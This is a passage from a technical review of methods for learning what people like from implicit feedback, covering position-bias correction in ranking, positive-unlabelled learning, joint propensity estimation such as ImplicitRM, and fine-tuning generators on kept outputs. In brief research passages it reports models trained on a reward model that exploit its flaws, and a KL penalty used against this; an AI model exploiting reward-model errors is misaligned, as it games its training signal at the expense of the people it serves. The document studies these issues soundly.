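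In an invented example, all users look at rank 1, where they click every relevant result and 60% of irrelevant ones. Half of users look at rank 2, where they click every relevant result they see and 20% of the irrelevant ones. A result that half of users find relevant then gets clicks from 80% of users at rank 1 and 30% at rank 2, so a click at rank 2 should count 2.7 times as much as one at rank 1. A result that no user finds relevant gets clicks from 60% of users at rank 1 and 10% at rank 2, so a click at rank 2 should count six times as much. The right weight depends on how relevant the result is, so choosing it would require knowing the relevance already.

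Vardasbi and colleagues fix this with an *affine* correction, which subtracts before dividing. They replace each click c with (c − β_k)/α_k, whose average is r(d). In the example, α is 0.4 at both ranks, while β is 0.6 at rank 1 and 0.1 at rank 2. The result that half of users find relevant averages (0.8 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.5 at rank 1 and (0.3 − 0.1)/0.4 = 0.5 at rank 2, and the irrelevant one averages zero at both. An unclicked result gets a negative score, which clicks from other users offset on average. The correction also doesn't assume that people like whatever they keep, since β_k is the chance that they keep something they dislike. For generated code that people leave in place without reading, β would be large.

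Results that never appeared on the page need a different correction. If a system displays only five results, the sixth has a propensity of zero on that page, which violates positivity. *Policy-Aware Unbiased Learning to Rank for Top-k Rankings* (Oosterhuis and de Rijke, 2020) solves this by averaging the propensity over all the pages that the logging policy might have shown. Suppose the system displays a result on one page in ten, in a position where half of users look. The policy-aware propensity is 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so each click counts 20 times. The older estimator uses only the propensity on the page where the click occurred, which is 0.5, so it would count each click twice and recover a tenth of the result's relevance.

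For this to work, the logging policy has to give every relevant result some chance of appearing, and the analyst has to know that chance. In their simulations, Oosterhuis and de Rijke changed only the last displayed result, which they drew at random from the results not already displayed. On a dataset with about 125 documents per search, the older estimator produced the best possible top five only when the system displayed more than 50 results. The policy-aware estimator came close no matter how few results the system displayed. Randomising the last place did little for the older estimator, because its weights didn't reflect the randomisation.

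*Doubly robust* estimators reduce the damage from both high variance and clipping. They start from a model's guess of how relevant a result is and use the clicks only to correct that guess. In the version by Oosterhuis, the estimate for a result is the average, over all logged pages, of

r̂ + (c − α_k r̂ − β_k) / e,

where r̂ is the guess and e is the result's average α_k under the logging policy, clipped if necessary. The bracket compares the click with the click rate that the guess implies. Earlier doubly robust estimators required knowing whether the user had looked at the result, which a click log doesn't record, so Oosterhuis uses the average effect α_k instead.

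In the earlier example, outputs had a propensity of 0.01, which was clipped to 0.02. If people like 50% of those outputs and the model guesses 40%, the doubly robust estimate averages 45%, because clipping halves only the 10-point correction to the model's guess. The clipped weights alone give an average of 25%. In Oosterhuis's simulations with five displayed results, the doubly robust estimator needed fewer than a million logged interactions to match inverse weighting with a billion.

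The name means that the estimate for a result is right on average if either the guess or e is right. But the formula uses α_k and β_k either way, so it does not protect against mistakes about how users look at the page and how much they trust it.

### Kept outputs and negative weights

The error measure of Joachims and colleagues adds up only the relevant results, so it requires no examples of irrelevant ones. A reward model or classifier has to learn from both kinds. As before, let L⁺ be the penalty on an output if people like it and L⁻ the penalty if they don't. Bekker, Robberechts and Davis (2018), in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption*, give each kept output the loss

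(1/e) L⁺ + (1 − 1/e) L⁻

and every other output the loss L⁻. A disliked output is never kept under their assumptions, so it always contributes L⁻, as it should. A liked output is kept with probability e, so on average it contributes

e × [(1/e) L⁺ + (1 − 1/e) L⁻] + (1 − e) L⁻ = L⁺.

The total is therefore correct on average for any fixed classifier, provided that the propensities are right.

The weight 1 − 1/e is negative whenever e is below one, which looks odd at first. A kept diagram with a propensity of 0.1 stands for ten liked diagrams, nine of which are probably somewhere among the unkept outputs, where the loss wrongly counts them as disliked. The weight of −9 cancels those nine mistakes. In the portraits-and-diagrams log, the cancellation is exact:

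| | Portraits | Diagrams |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 100 | 30 |
| Not kept, each counted as one disliked image | 400 | 470 |
| Liked images that each kept one counts for | 2 | 10 |
| Disliked images that each kept one counts for | −1 | −9 |
| Total liked | 200 | 300 |
| Total disliked | 400 − 100 = 300 | 470 − 270 = 200 |

With a constant propensity, this is the weighting that PU learning already uses under SCAR. The diagrams come first because the propensity is allowed to differ between portraits and diagrams. Bekker and Davis point out that a developer who knows the propensities can also train a classifier on the crude labels and divide its output by e(x). They consider this less robust than building the propensities into training, because it depends on the classifier's probabilities being accurate.

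Saito and colleagues reached the same loss from the side of recommendation. They write the contribution of each pair of a user and an item as

(s/e) L⁺ + (1 − s/e) L⁻,

where s is 1 if the user clicked the item. Setting s to 1 gives Bekker and colleagues' loss for a kept output, and setting it to 0 leaves L⁻. The main difference is in what e stands for. Saito and colleagues assume that users click every relevant item they see, so their e is the probability of exposure alone, whereas in PU learning it covers anything that might stop a liked item from entering the record.

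They tested the method, with clipping, on a dataset from a song recommendation service. The training ratings came from ordinary use of the service, but the test ratings were for songs picked at random, so popular songs had no advantage. They compared it with exposure matrix factorisation, an older method that gives more weight to items the user probably saw, because ignoring an item is stronger evidence of dislike if the user saw it. That is reasonable, but it makes the older method less accurate for items that few people see. On a standard measure of the top five recommendations, the new method scored 20.4% higher. It also did better on the top five among rare songs, though the older method was better at picking a single rare song.

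Saito and colleagues guessed the propensities in this test by dividing each song's popularity by that of the most popular song and taking the square root. A song can be popular because the service recommends it constantly or because people like it, and this formula penalises the song in either case. The gains suggest that a rough correction can be better than none, but they don't show that the propensities were accurate.

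Negative weights also bring back memorisation. With the logarithmic penalty, giving a kept diagram a 99% chance of being liked produces a loss of about −41, compared with about −13 under the constant propensity of 0.26. A flexible network therefore needs a safeguard like the floor that Kiryo and colleagues put on their estimate, especially for the kinds of output that people rarely keep.

### Control functions and measured leakage

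Two papers from 2026 address weaknesses in the weights. In *A Control Function Framework for Mitigating Position Bias*, Islam, Vasilaky and Zheleva (2026) replace propensities with a *control function*, a method econometricians use to separate the effect of a cause from the reasons why some people were exposed to it.

The method first trains a model to predict each result's logged rank from its recorded features, such as how well its text matches the search. The difference between the actual and predicted rank, called the residual, is the part of the position that the features don't explain. The method then trains a second model to predict clicks from the features plus extra inputs, each of which is a feature's distance from its average multiplied by the residual. These inputs are meant to absorb the influence of position during training, and the system sets them to zero when it ranks new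 results.

For this to work, the residuals have to vary more for some kinds of result than for others, as they might if the old ranker was less consistent on rare searches. Islam and colleagues found that this held on three standard datasets. The features also have to be unrelated to any unrecorded influence on clicks, which is harder to check. The researchers argue that this is plausible because the features exist before anyone ranks or clicks anything. But a feature such as a site's popularity can still be correlated with something unrecorded that attracts clicks, such as a familiar name.

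The results were good. The scores below are NDCG@10, which measures how close relevant results are to the top of the first ten and has a maximum of 1. All four rows use the same ranking algorithm and simulated clicks.

| Training signal | Yahoo | MSLR-WEB10K | Istella-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw clicks | 0.786 | 0.457 | 0.740 |
| Clicks with the best earlier correction | 0.789 | 0.464 | 0.741 |
| Clicks with a control function | 0.801 | 0.489 | 0.766 |
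| Human relevance judgments | 0.817 | 0.498 | 0.777 |

The earlier corrections gained very little over raw clicks here, but the control function closed between about half and four-fifths of the gap to human judgments. It also did best on real logs from the Chinese search engine Baidu. For the scores in the table, Islam and colleagues chose the settings using true relevance labels, which a developer with only a log would not have. When they instead used clicks, after removing the part that the residuals predicted, the scores were almost as good: 0.792, 0.490 and 0.762. The method handles only position bias so far, and they say that setting the extra inputs to zero may also discard some of what the model learned about relevance.

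Gong, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Information-Flow Framework for Unbiased Learning-to-Rank*, keep a doubly robust estimator but also try to measure the bias that remains after weighting. During training they penalise the *mutual information* (how much one quantity reveals about another) between the sources of bias and the channels, such as exposure and trust, through which bias reaches the learned scores. They also prove a limit on how much bias leaking through these channels can distort the estimated error.

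With only position bias simulated, their method scored an NDCG@10 of 0.756 on the Yahoo data, against 0.751 for the best alternative. When they added trust bias, it scored 0.740, against 0.715 for an older method that learns exposure probabilities from the clicks. Their estimates of those probabilities were still off by 0.237 on average, hardly better than the older method's 0.248, so measured leakage can be low even when the estimates are inaccurate. The penalty also covers only the kinds of bias included in the model.

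Islam and colleagues also cite work from 2025 that estimates exposure separately for each user, whereas the position-based model assumes that everybody reads down a page in the same way. Even with these estimates, the analyst still has to know where on the page each result appeared.

### What feeds of generated work leave out

Collections of generated work rarely include that information. Someone who downloads images from a public gallery can usually get the pictures and perhaps the number of likes, but not who scrolled past each picture or where it was on the page at the time. Sorting by popularity makes this worse, because early likes move a picture up the page, where it collects more. The control function doesn't help, because its first stage predicts the logged rank, which is missing here.

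Policy-aware weights require the probability that the system would have shown each item. The company running a gallery could work this out from its own software, but an outsider could not. Even the company would have trouble with the generator, which hardly ever produces the same picture twice. It would have to decide what counts as a kind of picture and estimate how often the generator produces each kind.

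A chatbot user normally gets one answer at a time, so there is no rank to correct for and exposure is close to certain. Nearly all the variation in the propensity comes from whether a satisfied user bothers to copy or share the answer, which experiments designed for search don't measure. A company could survey its users about this, but outsiders can only guess at the propensities, as Saito and colleagues did from song popularity, or try to infer them from the same records they want to correct.

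## Estimating preference and propensity together

Propensities measured by experiment go out of date when the page or people's habits change. In *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Unbiased Propensity Estimation*, Ai, Bi and colleagues (2018) simulated such a change by measuring position bias in a shuffling experiment and then altering it before training. When position bias was weaker in training than in the experiment, rankers trained with weights from the experiment did worse than rankers trained on raw clicks. Researchers who have only a log that someone else collected can't run such an experiment at all.

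The alternative is to learn both factors from the log. A developer fits a model of preference, f(x), and a model of propensity, e(x), so that their product matches what people kept as closely as possible. Either model would be easy to fit if the other were known. A developer who knew which outputs people liked could calculate the propensity as the share of those that people kept, and one who knew the propensities could recover the preferences with inverse weights. Joint methods therefore start from a guess and improve the two models in turn.

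### Guess, refit, repeat

The standard procedure of this kind is expectation-maximisation (EM), which fits models when part of the data is hidden. Bekker and colleagues designed a version for SAR data in which each round has three steps.

1. Estimate the chance that people like each unkept output, given that they didn't keep it. This is f(1 − e) / (1 − fe), the chance that people like the output without keeping it divided by the chance that they don't keep it for any reason. Kept outputs count as liked with certainty.
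2. Refit the preference model. Each output enters the training data twice, once as liked and once as disliked, weighted by the chances from step 1.
3. Refit the propensity model to predict which outputs people kept, weighting each output by its chance of being liked. Outputs that people probably dislike then have little influence on the propensity.

The rounds continue until both the fit to the log and the propensities stabilize, because the fit can stop improving while the propensities are still changing.

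The procedure can go wrong on the log of portraits and diagrams. If the developer starts by guessing 50% for every preference and every propensity, each unkept image has a one-in-three chance of being liked. For portraits, the 100 kept images and a third of the 400 others make 233 liked images, so the new preference is 47% and the new propensity is 43%. For diagrams, the same calculation gives 37% and 16%. Multiplying preference by propensity gives 20% for portraits and 6% for diagrams, which exactly match the shares kept in the log, so the procedure stops after one round and wrongly ranks portraits above diagrams. Any starting guess that is the same for both kinds would also put portraits first.

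Bekker and colleagues avoid this by requiring the propensity to depend on fewer features than the preference does. Suppose the propensity depends only on whether an image is a portrait or a diagram, while preference also depends on what the image shows. SCAR then holds within the portraits and within the diagrams. If people like every portrait of their own dog and keep half of those, the propensity for all portraits must be 0.5, and dividing 20% by 0.5 gives the correct 40%. Diagrams likewise need some kind that people always like. EM fits portraits and diagrams together, so information from one can help where the other lacks such a kind.

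To test the method, the researchers added four artificial yes-or-no features to each of eight datasets. These features determined the propensities, which ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. Overall, EM did significantly better than two methods that assume SCAR and a third that treats everything unlabelled as negative. The mean squared error of its propensity estimates was below 0.1 on every dataset except one about mushrooms. An error below 0.1 is easy to achieve, since guessing 0.5 for everything would give at most 0.09, but many of the errors were close to zero. The researchers specified which features governed the propensity, whereas a developer with a log of saved pictures would have to decide that by judgment.

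### Two logistic functions

Another approach lets both factors depend on all the features but restricts their shape. In the *double logistic model*, preference and propensity are each a logistic function σ of a weighted sum of the features:

P(s=1 | x) = σ(β₀ + β·x) × σ(γ₀ + γ·x).

Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022), in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data*, proved that the product of two logistic functions determines both functions, but not which is which. The proof needs the product at all values of x, so it doesn't help when the only feature is whether an image is a portrait or a diagram, because two observed rates can't determine four coefficients.

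The two factors can trade places, so a log that fits the model doesn't show which one is preference. The researchers assume that preference is the factor whose coefficients have the larger sum of absolute values. That may be false for a chatbot, where whether the user asked a factual question could affect copying more than it affects satisfaction.

Even the right model is hard to fit, because the search can get stuck in a poor solution. Furmańczyk and colleagues found that maximising the likelihood of the log directly worked worse than a method they call TM. TM fits the preference model much as EM does. It then fits the propensity model only to kept items and to unkept ones whose estimated preference exceeds a threshold. Tests on ten datasets with constant propensities compared each method's probabilities with those of a model trained on the true labels or, for two artificial datasets, with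 the true probabilities. TM's were the closest on average on eight of the ten. When the propensity was itself a logistic function, an earlier EM method called LBE was more accurate on average.

Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data*, keep the two logistic functions and minimise a joint loss, which for each item is

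−s log(fe) − (1 − s) log(1 − fe).

They acknowledge that nobody can check in practice whether preference has the larger coefficients. Their algorithm, JERM, therefore treats the two functions differently. For each kept item, it finds the most similar unkept item, which they call a "spy", and counts it as positive. It adds every other unkept item that looks at least as likely to be positive as the least likely spy. It then fits propensity to these presumed positives and the kept items, refits preference with the joint loss, and repeats.

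The experiments compared JERM with rival methods on 20 datasets and counted a win when JERM's average accuracy was clearly higher. With a logistic propensity and 30% of positives labelled, JERM beat the EM method of Bekker and colleagues on 18 datasets and TM on 14, without losing to either. Against LBE, it won three, lost one and tied 16. With a constant propensity, it lost to TM more often than it won.

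These tests were easier than a real log might be. In every simulation with a varying propensity, the propensity rose with the same weighted sum of features that predicted the positive class, so ranking items by their chance of being labelled would have put them in about the right order without any correction. None of these simulations resembled the example of the portraits and diagrams, where people keep less of the kind they prefer.

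### Clicks that train two models

The position-based model of search already includes the restriction that position affects exposure but not relevance. Ai and colleagues use this in their *dual learning algorithm*. Its propensity model has a single number for each position, and its ranker can use everything about a result except its position.

Each click trains both the ranker and the propensity model. For the ranker, a click at rank k gets the usual inverse weight, e₁/e_k, where e_k is the estimated chance that users look at that rank. For the propensity model, the same click gets weight r₁/r_k, where r_k is the ranker's estimate of how relevant the result at that rank is. A click on a result that seems irrelevant is therefore stronger evidence that users look at that rank. The algorithm updates both models after each batch of searches.

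Ai and colleagues show that the ranker and the propensity model converge to the best ranker and the correct propensities if each model's loss has a single optimum when the other model is held fixed. The propensity model meets this condition, but their ranker is a neural network, which generally does not. They also suspect that the method works badly when even the best available ranker is poor.

In simulations on Yahoo search data, a ranker trained on raw clicks had an NDCG@10 of 0.704. Using weights from a shuffling experiment raised this to 0.725, dual learning raised it to 0.729, and training on human judgments raised it to 0.740. Dual learning also adapted when the researchers changed the position bias. They then trained rankers on about 3.3 million real sessions from a commercial search engine, and assessors judged the results for 100 searches. Dual learning scored 0.421, compared with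 0.358 for raw clicks and 0.419 for the better of two older click models. On a measure that emphasises the first good result, its lead over that click model was larger, 0.582 to 0.521.

*Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality* (Hager, Deffayet and colleagues, 2024), a later test on more real data, was less encouraging. It used logs from Baidu and expert ratings for about 7,000 searches. Four ways of estimating the position bias, one of them a joint method, gave similar results, so the bias was probably real and the estimates roughly right. Correcting for the bias improved small rankers trained on fixed features slightly or not at all. Among language models trained from scratch, the best used no correction and scored 8.478 on a measure of the top ten results, while the same model with dual learning scored 7.802. However, a simpler joint method, a "two-tower" model that adds a relevance score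 and a position score, scored 7.456, up from 7.251 for its uncorrected version.

The corrected models that predict click probabilities did predict clicks better, but their rankings did not reliably move closer to the experts' judgments. Hager and colleagues suggest several possible reasons. The experts may value different things than users do, and they rated many poor documents of a kind that rarely appears in the click log. The search engine's ranker may also have been too good to leave much room for improvement. *Unidentified and Confounded?* (2025) discusses a related problem in which two-tower models rank worse as the logging policy gets better at putting relevant results on top.

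### Four hidden groups

A chatbot log has no positions, so a joint method has to separate preference from propensity another way. ImplicitRM, by Wang and colleagues, trains a reward model from actions such as copying an answer. A user copies an answer only if they like it and are disposed to act, and the method sorts answers by these two conditions. Copied answers are *positive and active*. Uncopied ones are *negative and active*, *positive and passive* or *negative and passive*, and the method estimates the probability of each.

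For an uncopied answer, let p be the estimated probability that the user likes the answer and t the estimated probability that the user is disposed to act. The group probabilities are then

- negative and active: (1 − p)t / (1 − pt)
- positive and passive: p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)
- negative and passive: (1 − p)(1 − t) / (1 − pt).

The published formulas also include a small constant for numerical stability. With p = 0.6 and t = 0.1, the true values for diagrams, an unkept diagram has a 4% chance of being negative and active, a 57% chance of being positive and passive, and a 38% chance of being negative and passive.

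Write PA, NA, PP and NP for the four probabilities, with PA equal to 1 for a copied answer and 0 for any other. The loss for the preference model is the average of

−(PA + PP) log p − (NA + NP) log(1 − p),

and the loss for the action model is the average of

−(PA + NA) log t − (PP + NP) log(1 − t).

A pretrained language model, which stays fixed, processes each prompt and answer. Two small neural networks take its internal representation of the final token as input, one to estimate p and the other t. For each batch, the program computes p and t, works out the group probabilities, holds them fixed, and takes one step to reduce each loss. It then repeats this with the new p and t. After training, the network for p is the reward model.

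The weight on "liked" in the preference loss is the same as in step 1 of the EM method. A little algebra also shows that, apart from the small constant, each update is exactly a gradient step on the loss Rejchel and colleagues use for joint risk minimisation, with neural networks in place of logistic functions.

### Results on simulated copies

Wang and colleagues tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of rated answers. HelpSteer has helpfulness ratings, UltraFeedback has overall scores from GPT-4, and PKU-SafeRLHF has labels for how harmful an answer is. They split the answers in each dataset into liked and disliked at the median rating, simulated which of the liked answers users would copy, and hid the rest of the labels during training. The table gives R² on the true labels of new answers, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always predicting the average.

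| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied answers treated as disliked | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| SDR (a doubly robust method) | 0.179 | 0.365 | 0.695 |
| Unbiased PU estimator | 0.255 | 0.456 | 0.604 |
| Non-negative PU estimator | 0.279 | 0.467 | 0.647 |
| LaGAM (a newer PU method) | 0.232 | 0.465 | 0.754 |
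| SelectMix (a method for noisy labels) | 0.279 | 0.475 | 0.735 |
| ImplicitRM | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

ImplicitRM had the highest R² on all three datasets. It had the lowest mean absolute error only on PKU-SafeRLHF, and SelectMix had a lower error than ImplicitRM on the other two. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the weighting methods, because the researchers adapted them by treating uncopied answers as disliked. Inverse weighting with the negative weights described earlier would avoid this problem.

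ImplicitRM's advantage was largest when users copied few of the answers they liked. When they copied a tenth of them, its R² on UltraFeedback was about 0.65 higher than that of a method that treated uncopied answers as disliked. The lead fell to 0.10 when users copied nine-tenths.

The researchers then used reward models trained on PKU-SafeRLHF to fine-tune two chatbots with reinforcement learning, and had another model, DeepSeek-V3.2, judge whether the chatbots' answers to harmful requests were safe. For Qwen2.5-7B, the percentages of safe answers were:

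| Reward model | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncopied answers treated as disliked | 83.8 | 90.1 | 76.5 |
| LaGAM | 90.6 | 94.1 | 83.7 |
| SelectMix | 90.3 | 94.4 | 84.1 |
| ImplicitRM | 92.6 | 97.1 | 88.3 |

ImplicitRM also came first with the smaller Qwen3-4B, where it raised the HarmBench score from 90.8 to 98.2. The judge counted any refusal as safe, so a chatbot that refused every request would have scored 100. The benchmarks didn't measure whether the chatbots stayed useful.

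### What the guarantee requires

Wang and colleagues prove that their preference loss is unbiased if the estimated group probabilities equal the true ones. The proof is sound, but meeting its condition is as hard as the original problem. Suppose users copy a share k of some kind of answer, and an uncopied answer of that kind has a probability PP of being positive and passive. Users then like a share k + (1 − k)PP of those answers. For diagrams this is 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.574 = 0.60. A developer can read k from the log, so one who also knew the true PP could calculate the preference without training anything.

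In practice the group probabilities come from the models being trained, so the guarantee no longer applies. Bekker and colleagues had already warned about a loss with the same weights. A model that predicts that people like everything gets a loss of zero, because it also classifies every unkept output as liked. In the portraits-and-diagrams log, the true preferences get a loss of 0.67, so a developer who picked the model with the lower preference loss would pick the wrong one. Holding the group probabilities fixed during each step keeps the program from just minimizing the preference loss to zero. But its updates follow the joint loss, which is the same for both explanations, since universal liking with propensities of 0.2 and 0.06 also fits the log perfectly.

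The methods differ most in what they rely on to keep preference and propensity apart:

| Method | Preference model | Propensity model | What separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM for SAR data | Any classifier, all features | Any classifier, some features | The propensity ignores some features |
| Double logistic model | Logistic, all features | Logistic, all features | The shape of the functions, and larger coefficients for preference |
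| JERM | Logistic, all features | Logistic, all features | As above in theory; in practice, spies presumed positive |
| Dual learning | Any ranker, without position | One number per position | Position does not affect relevance |
| ImplicitRM | Neural network, all features | Neural network, all features | Nothing in the training loop |

ImplicitRM's two networks have the same design and take the same representation as input, and exchanging p and t in the formulas only exchanges the two losses, so nothing in the loop determines which network should learn preference. The high R² means that the networks did not swap roles in these tests, but a developer with a real log would have no true labels to check this.

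### A constant propensity after all

The simulation also affects how to interpret the results. Wang and colleagues simulated users who always acted on answers they liked and had a 50% chance of acting on each answer they disliked. They then hid copies at random until the desired share of liked answers remained on record. Action therefore depends on the true preference, whereas the model assumes that the two are independent once the features are known.

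That mismatch is less serious than it looks. Nobody copies a disliked answer in this simulation, so the 50% does not affect the log. The model only has to estimate the chance of action among liked answers, which is the propensity as defined here, and it can do so whether or not the chance is different for disliked answers.

The bigger problem is that every liked answer in the simulated logs has the same propensity (SCAR), so the logs lack the difference between factual questions and open-ended chat that motivates the method. Wang and colleagues attribute part of ImplicitRM's success to its handling of uneven propensities, citing a drop in R² on PKU-SafeRLHF from 0.787 to 0.646 when they froze the action network. Since the propensities in these logs were not uneven, freezing the network probably hurt because it fixed the propensity at a bad value.

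The experiments are good evidence that ImplicitRM can compete with PU methods under the assumption that PU methods usually make. They don't show whether it would rank a good conversation above a mediocre factual answer that people copy more often. The labels also differ from what users keep. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a "liked" answer is one that annotators considered less harmful, but someone who asks a chatbot for malware and gets it will probably copy the code.

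A proper test of a joint method would need data on real behaviour and an independent record of what the same people liked. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) has a small dataset of roughly this kind, which pairs workers' mouse movements and other signals with their stated preferences for 695 pairs of answers. It reports that the movements made reward models much more accurate, but those models learned from the stated preferences, which a log of copies doesn't contain.

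## Training directly on kept outputs without correction

Joint methods try to estimate what people like before anyone trains a generator on the result. A developer could skip that step and fine-tune the generator (continue its training) on only the outputs people kept. Although a log leaves out a lot, when people choose among a model's own samples, the samples they keep differ from the rest in whatever way people care about, so a model that imitates them moves towards what people choose. The developer also avoids errors from a wrong propensity or class prior, and erratic results from huge weights.

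### One round of choosing

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) calculated how far one round of training on kept outputs moves a model. The model draws K outputs independently, and a person picks one by Luce's rule, which makes the chance of picking an output x proportional to its weight, exp(r(x)). The reward r(x) measures how much people like x. Adding 0.69 to an output's reward doubles its weight.

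Let p₀(x) be the probability that the model produces x. Output x can turn up in any of the K places, each time with probability p₀(x), and it then has to beat K − 1 random rivals. Adding up the K places gives the probability that the picked output is x:

p₁(x) = p₀(x) × K × E[ exp r(x) / (exp r(x) + the rivals' total weight) ],

where E averages over the rivals. Fine-tuning makes the training examples as probable as possible, and a flexible enough model with enough data does this by reproducing their distribution. So p₁ describes the fine-tuned model as well as the picked outputs. An output with an average chance of winning, 1/K, stays as common as before, and outputs with better chances become more common.

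As K grows, the average weight in the choice set settles at its average over everything the model produces, and the formula simplifies to

p₁(x) = p₀(x) exp r(x) / E[exp r].

Suppose a model answers some prompt with watercolours half the time and sketches the other half, and a watercolour has twice the weight of a sketch. The system shows two pictures at a time. A quarter of the pairs contain only watercolours. Half are mixed, and the watercolour wins two-thirds of those. Watercolours therefore make up 1/4 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 58% of the winners, and of the fine-tuned model's output. With grids of four the figure is 63%, and it approaches 67% as the grids grow. The losing pictures affect the result even though they are never in the training set, because which pictures win depends on what they were shown with.

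The size of the choice set, K, also limits how much a single round can change. No output can become more than K times as common, so Ferbach and colleagues describe a small K as a form of regularisation. For example, if 1% of a model's pictures are in a style that gives each of them 100 times the weight of any other picture, the large-K formula would raise that style's share to 50%. Grids of four would raise it only to 3.8%, because most grids don't contain a picture in that style.

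### The match with reward maximisation

Developers who have a reward model usually train the generator to maximise

E_p[r] − β KL(p, p₀).

The first term is the average reward of the new model p. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far p has moved from the original model, and β sets how strongly that movement is penalized. The penalty makes the model less likely to exploit errors in the reward model or forget other skills. The best p is proportional to p₀(x) exp(r(x)/β). With β = 1, this is exactly the large-K result. Fine-tuning on the winners thus solves the standard problem without a reward model or any record of the losers, which Ferbach and colleagues call surprising.

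In the example, the reward is 0.69 for watercolours and 0 for sketches. The original model scores 0.35 on this objective. A model that makes 67% watercolours scores 0.41, the maximum. One that makes only watercolours scores 0, because the penalty equals the reward.

People's behaviour sets β in this method, whereas a developer using a reward model can choose it. If people choose almost at random, the weights are nearly equal and fine-tuning changes the model very little, but if they are very consistent, it changes the model a lot. Repeating the process weakens the penalty, since t rounds correspond to β = 1/t.

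### Learning from acceptance alone

People don't have to choose from a set for this to work. If they keep each output with some probability P(kept | x), Bayes' rule gives the distribution of kept outputs as

p₀(x) P(kept | x) / P(kept).

*Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) derives the same expression by starting instead from the goal of maximising the probability that people prefer what the model produces. It uses expectation-maximisation, in which the first step computes the distribution of preferred outputs from the current model and the second fits a new model to that distribution. When the feedback consists of yes-or-no labels, the second step is ordinary fine-tuning on the accepted outputs.

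One experiment used Gemma 2B, a small language model. The model gave four answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The top two counted as accepted and the other two as rejected. Training on accepted answers alone raised the reward and stayed stable with or without a KL penalty. Training on rejected answers alone needed a strong penalty. The model trained on both learned fastest, but it was also the quickest to exploit flaws in the reward model, after which an independent judge rated its answers lower.

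In a robot experiment in the same paper, imitating only the accepted moves worked poorly. The researchers had 140,000 recorded attempts at stacking objects, many of them poor, and labelled the moves in the first 40,000 as accepted or rejected. Imitating all the attempts earned an average reward of 24, and imitating only the accepted moves earned 27. Imitating everything while also avoiding the rejected moves earned 77, and combining all three signals earned 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues attribute the low reward from accepted moves alone to the shortage of accepted examples, and say they built the dataset in a way that made this effect strong. But a log of kept outputs can easily have the same shortage, and it has no reliable rejections to compensate.

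Another argument for plain fine-tuning is that it raises a guaranteed minimum for the share of the new model's outputs that people would keep. Let R be 1 if people keep an output x and 0 otherwise, and let p(x) and p₀(x) be the new and old models' probabilities of producing x. The share is then the average of R × p(x)/p₀(x) over the old model's outputs. Because u ≥ 1 + log u, replacing the ratio with 1 plus its logarithm never raises this average. The part of the result that depends on the new model is exactly what fine-tuning on kept outputs maximises. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) gives this proof, following Qin and Springenberg.

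That minimum can be far below the share people would actually keep. If people keep 20% of watercolours and 10% of sketches, they keep 15% of the output of an original model that produces equal numbers of each. Fine-tuning on the kept pictures gives a model that produces 67% watercolours. People keep 16.7% of its output, and the guaranteed minimum is 15.8%. For a model that produces 95% watercolours, the true share is 19.5%, but the minimum is only 9.9%. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) explains that the bound loosens as the new model moves away from the old one. To address this, Qin and Springenberg weight each example by p(x)/p₀(x), within limits, which lets training go further. Whether a developer should want that depends on how closely what people keep matches what they like. Stopping early at least preserves some sketches.

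Fine-tuning also gives every example the same weight, however well the model already handles the prompt. *Online Self-Weighted Fine-Tuning* (2026) proposes subtracting the model's current probability of success from that weight, so an example gets a weight of 0.1 if the model succeeds 90% of the time and 0.8 if it succeeds 20% of the time. This works for questions with known answers, but for kept outputs the developer would need to know how often people disliked the model's other attempts, which records of kept outputs don't include.

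### Contrast without human negatives

Several methods keep the positive examples but add something to compare them with. The oldest comes from recommendation. Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2012), in *BPR*, assume that a user prefers every item they bought or viewed to every item they didn't. Their method, Bayesian personalised ranking, gives each item a score and maximises the sum of

log σ(score of a kept item − score of an unkept item)

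over such pairs, minus a penalty on large parameters. They point out that a flexible model that learned to score every unkept item zero could not rank those items at all, and they are the ones a shop wants to recommend. BPR never compares two unkept items, so it leaves their order open.

The pairwise form doesn't correct for propensity, however. If the log of portraits and diagrams came from one user, it would contain 100 × 470 = 47,000 pairs in which the user kept the portrait but not the diagram, and 30 × 400 = 12,000 of the opposite kind. A model given only the kind of image would estimate an 80% probability that the user prefers a portrait to a diagram, although the user likes more of the diagrams.

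Newer methods use the model's own samples for contrast. Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*, call theirs SPIN. In each round the current model answers the prompts in a dataset, and a new model learns to tell the dataset's answers from these. Let A be the logarithm of how many times more probable the new model makes the dataset's answer than the current model does, and B the same for the current model's answer. The loss is

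log(1 + exp(−λ(A − B))),

where λ controls the size of the step. The new model then replaces the current one, and the next round begins.

SPIN raised a fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter model's average score on six benchmarks from 58.14 to 63.16, using 50,000 prompts from data the model had already trained on. Further ordinary fine-tuning on the full dataset added less than one point. OpenAI's models wrote the dataset's answers, so this did not test training on outputs that users kept.

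Chen and colleagues prove that self-play stops when the model matches the dataset. With λ = 1 and perfect training, this takes one round. If the dataset consists of winners from pairs of watercolours and sketches, self-play ends with the model producing 58% watercolours, just as perfect fine-tuning would. Self-play can help a model fit limited data more closely, but the model still reproduces any bias in the data.

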